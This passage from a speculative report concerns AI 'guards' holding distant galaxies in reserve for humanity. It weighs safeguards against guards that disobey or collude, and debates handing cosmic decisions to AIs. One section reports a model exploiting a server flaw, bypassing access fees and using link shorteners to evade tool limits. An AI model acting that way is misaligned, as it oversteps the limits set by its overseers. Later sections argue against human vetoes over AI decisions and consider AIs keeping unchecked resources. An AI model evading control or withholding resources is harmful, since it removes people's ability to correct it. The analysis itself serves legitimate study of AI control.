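| Far side of the Milky Way | About 75,000 light years | About 75,000 years | None |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million light years | About 2.5 million years | None |
| Virgo cluster | 50 million light years | About 50 million years | In about 100 billion years |
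| A distant galaxy | 1 billion light years | About 1 billion years | In about 50 billion years |
| A very distant galaxy | 8 billion light years | About 12 billion years | In about 13 billion years |

These dates leave plenty of time for a short reflection. If people reflect for a million years, their instructions can still reach all but about one in 5,000 of the galaxies reachable today. For waits of that length, the arrangement's weak point is that the senders will never hear back from most of the guards.

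A plan that combines reflection on Earth with waiting for a colder universe fails because the wait is too long. Even the earlier of the two proposed waking dates is 270 billion years away. To reach a galaxy one billion light years away by then, a message would have to leave Earth within about 50 billion years. People on Earth would therefore have to decide at least 220 billion years before the guard used any resources, and nothing they learned afterwards could reach it. This conclusion is an original inference from an expansion rate and a waking date given in separate works, and it assumes that dark energy stays constant.

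Anyone who wants both benefits has to send the decision-makers with the reserve or decide beforehand. Sending them could mean carrying human minds in storage and waking them at the chosen time. The people in each cluster would then decide for their own cluster, so humanity would not make a single decision together. They would also wake under the control of a machine that had run the cluster for billions of years. Someone on Earth would have to choose whom to send, and that choice could settle much of the outcome in advance.

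The designers could decide beforehand by leaving the guard a constitution, with instructions such as "settle the galaxy unless an earlier civilisation turns out to own it". The more cases the constitution covers, the fewer decisions remain open. The designers could also tell the AI to work out what people would have wanted, as in proposals for coherent extrapolated volition, but then the AI makes the decision.

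### Making the holder obey

A guard that can keep everybody out can keep its beneficiaries out too. Making it stronger raises s, the chance that no rival takes the reserve, but also makes it harder for the beneficiaries to overrule the guard. A guard just weak enough for them to defeat would work only if they were stronger than every rival, in which case they would hardly need a guard. A secret code that disabled the guard would avoid this problem, but a rival who found the code could take the reserve.

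*Verification* means checking the guard before launch, while people can still take it apart. Forethought expects backups, error correction and formally verified software to make its nightwatchmen almost perfectly reliable. But a mathematical proof covers only what is in the specification. It can show that a machine will release the star on a valid order from "the beneficiary" without showing whom the machine will recognise as the beneficiary.

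Nearby stars could provide a test. If 1% of guards were disobedient, the chance that 299 chosen at random would all obey would be only 5%, so 299 successes in a row would be fairly good evidence that fewer than 1% are disobedient. Astronomers know of about 340 stellar systems within 33 light years. The beneficiaries could order the release of those first and have all the results within about 70 years. But an AI that wanted the distant galaxies could hand over the nearby stars and keep everything nobody could check.

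*Several independent guards* could watch one another. If each star has three guards, any two of which can overrule the third, a 10% chance that each disobeys becomes a 2.8% chance that two or more do. This assumes that they fail independently. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that all three share, the risk can't fall below 5%, however many copies there are. Guards could also collude, or fight over the star they were meant to protect. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a similar check for governments that hand power to AIs, in which the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind would all have to agree on the plan while human and AI investigators looked for collusion. At a distant star, any investigators would also have to be machines.

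*Expiry dates* would end a guard's authority unless somebody renewed it, but the guard would still have its weapons. A physical limit on its power supply would be more convincing. Plutonium-238, which powers the Voyager probes, loses half its strength every 88 years, so a guard with no other power source would have about a thousandth of its original supply after 880 years. But a guard that has to last a million years must be able to repair and refuel itself, so it could replace the power it lost. If the limit did work, the reserve would be open to whoever was closest when the power ran out.

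*Default release* tells the guard what to do with the star if no valid order comes by a certain date. Its benefit shows up in the earlier example, where the right use is worth 100 and a guess is worth 50. Take the same losses to nature and rivals, a guard that is 95% likely to obey, and an even chance that a valid order arrives. Without a default, holding is worth

100 × 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 38,

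so it is better to choose now. If the guard otherwise carries out today's best guess, the missing order costs half the value and not all of it, and holding is worth about 56.

Default release looks like the most useful of the four safeguards, because distance doesn't weaken it and it helps when the beneficiaries have died out or can't agree. It doesn't protect against an AI that ignores its orders. It also gives anyone who likes the default a reason to block votes, steal keys or jam signals so that the beneficiaries can't reach a decision.

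### What current AI systems do

Today's models are far less capable than a guard would have to be, but people can already see whether models follow the restrictions they are given. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour by its model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites.

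Anthropic found that the cases had minimal impact and considered them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The model treated some restrictions as obstacles, which would be a dangerous habit in a guard whose job depends on respecting limits, though the cases don't show an AI trying to keep anything for itself. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, which it could do because it controlled the computers the model was running on.

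Developers are also writing rules about obedience. Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Writing these rules down doesn't show that models will follow them. A guard would also need a narrower shutdown rule, because it would protect nothing if anyone could shut it down. It would have to accept shutdown from its beneficiaries and resist it from everyone else, which depends on the signatures and keys described earlier. The ban on hidden reasoning would help only while someone was close enough to read that reasoning.

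### Whether any default is neutral

None of the obvious defaults is neutral between people who disagree about what should be done with the stars.

| What the guard does if no order comes | Whom this favours |
|---|---|
| Leaves the star idle for ever | People who value wilderness, or who think that creating nobody is better than risking great suffering |
| Admits whoever arrives first | Groups that expand fastest |
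| Divides the reserve among groups that existed at launch | The living, over people with later ideas |
| Creates settlers of its own | Those who want more lives, and whoever designed the settlers |
| Works out what people would have wanted | Those who trust AI to reason about ethics |

Leaving the star idle is the fairest of these options while instructions can still arrive, because it is the only one the beneficiaries can later replace with any of the others. After the last date for sending instructions, it becomes a permanent choice like the rest.

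The designers could then divide galaxies among people with different moral views in proportion to each view's support. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example in which, after reflection, 50% of people are totalists, 20% hold critical-level views, and 30% hold person-affecting views, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people. Out of 20 billion galaxies, these groups would get 10 billion, 4 billion and 6 billion respectively. The last group might have little use for their galaxies and could trade them for something they wanted closer to home.

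Division works less well when one group considers another's galaxies harmful. Critical-level theorists might think a totalist galaxy, full of lives below their threshold, is about as bad as one of their own is good. They would then value the division at 4 − 10 = −6 billion of their own galaxies, and would prefer to leave everything empty. They might accept a division that limited what each side could do, but the guards would have to enforce those limits.

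### Letting AIs decide

The original claim's restriction to humans is open to challenge. Bostrom argues that humanity probably isn't alone and that much more powerful beings, possibly alien civilisations, gods or the operators of a simulation we live in, may have established norms. He thinks it may be unwise and objectionable to insist that human norms prevail at all costs, and that we should build superintelligence that would be a good "cosmic citizen". He raises the possibility of preserving options for using resources, along with a willingness to use them morally, until we know more about those norms. That would be a reserve for more than just humans, though the case for it depends on beings nobody has detected.

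Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions, including what to do with space. AIs could be more virtuous than people because their makers can aim for virtue, whereas evolution did not. They will be better at difficult reasoning, and they can act fast enough to handle the crises that superintelligence may bring. People often ignore moral conclusions they find strange or inconvenient. Bentham's Bulldog expects that most people wouldn't care much if an AI proved that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously.

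The essay answers the worry that such AIs would have alien values by arguing that human values will change beyond recognition anyway unless somebody freezes them, which would be like letting ancient Egyptians impose their values for ever. It concludes that handing over would at least point the change in a better direction. But a reserve keeps that option open, since people could reflect for a thousand years with AI advice and then hand over the stars if they were convinced.

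The essay sets six conditions for handing over to AIs. The AIs should show strong evidence of good motives, skill at philosophy, willingness to revise their values, stable preferences, sufficient intelligence, and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. Skill at philosophy will be the hardest to establish, because there are no known correct answers to check against. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers and designing benchmarks, but these would mainly test whether an AI argues well by present standards, and the AIs are supposed to correct errors that those standards miss.

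Much of the argument depends on the essay's low estimate of what people will achieve. Its rough guess is that a future without deliberate moral guidance would be worth less than 10% of a good compromise between moral views, which in turn would be worth less than 10% of the best outcome, so an unguided future would be worth less than 1% of the best outcome. If handing over to AIs with the wrong values would be worth nothing, a handover is worth the risk once the chance of success exceeds 1%. If the AIs' mistakes could be as bad as the best outcome is good, the chance has to exceed 50%. Both thresholds are this report's own calculation, and they differ only because they assume different consequences of failure, which nobody can test yet.

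Bentham's Bulldog also opposes giving humans a veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison is weak because in chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Speed is also a poor argument against a veto over distant stars. A thousand years of human review would lose about one part in five million of the reachable galaxies, a small loss for the chance to catch a serious error. A veto on releasing stars is more reasonable than a veto on every decision in a fast-moving emergency.

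The essay's compromise would let humans control the solar system and "a big slice of resources", while AIs used the rest of the cosmos for whatever they judged morally most important. Bostrom gives a reason many people might accept this. Human wants are fairly easy to satisfy, and most of us would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. The Milky Way alone has more than ten stars for every person alive. Humans would also keep the part of the universe that they can send instructions to fastest and inspect most easily.

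But the compromise gives up on holding anything farther away for humans. Bentham's Bulldog would like humans to be able to reverse an early handover through a legal process such as a constitutional convention. That could work in the solar system, but a convention on Earth could not recall AIs that had already started rebuilding a galaxy a billion light years away. To keep the handover reversible, the AIs would have to begin with nearby projects and leave distant galaxies in reserve until people were satisfied with the results.

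People would also need some assurance that the AIs would keep the bargain. Even if defenders can hold off attackers a thousand times as strong, AIs with billions of galaxies could eventually send a larger force than that against a human civilisation with only one. Someone might prefer the compromise because they doubt that a guard would ever give up a star, but they would then have to trust far more powerful AIs to leave the Milky Way alone.
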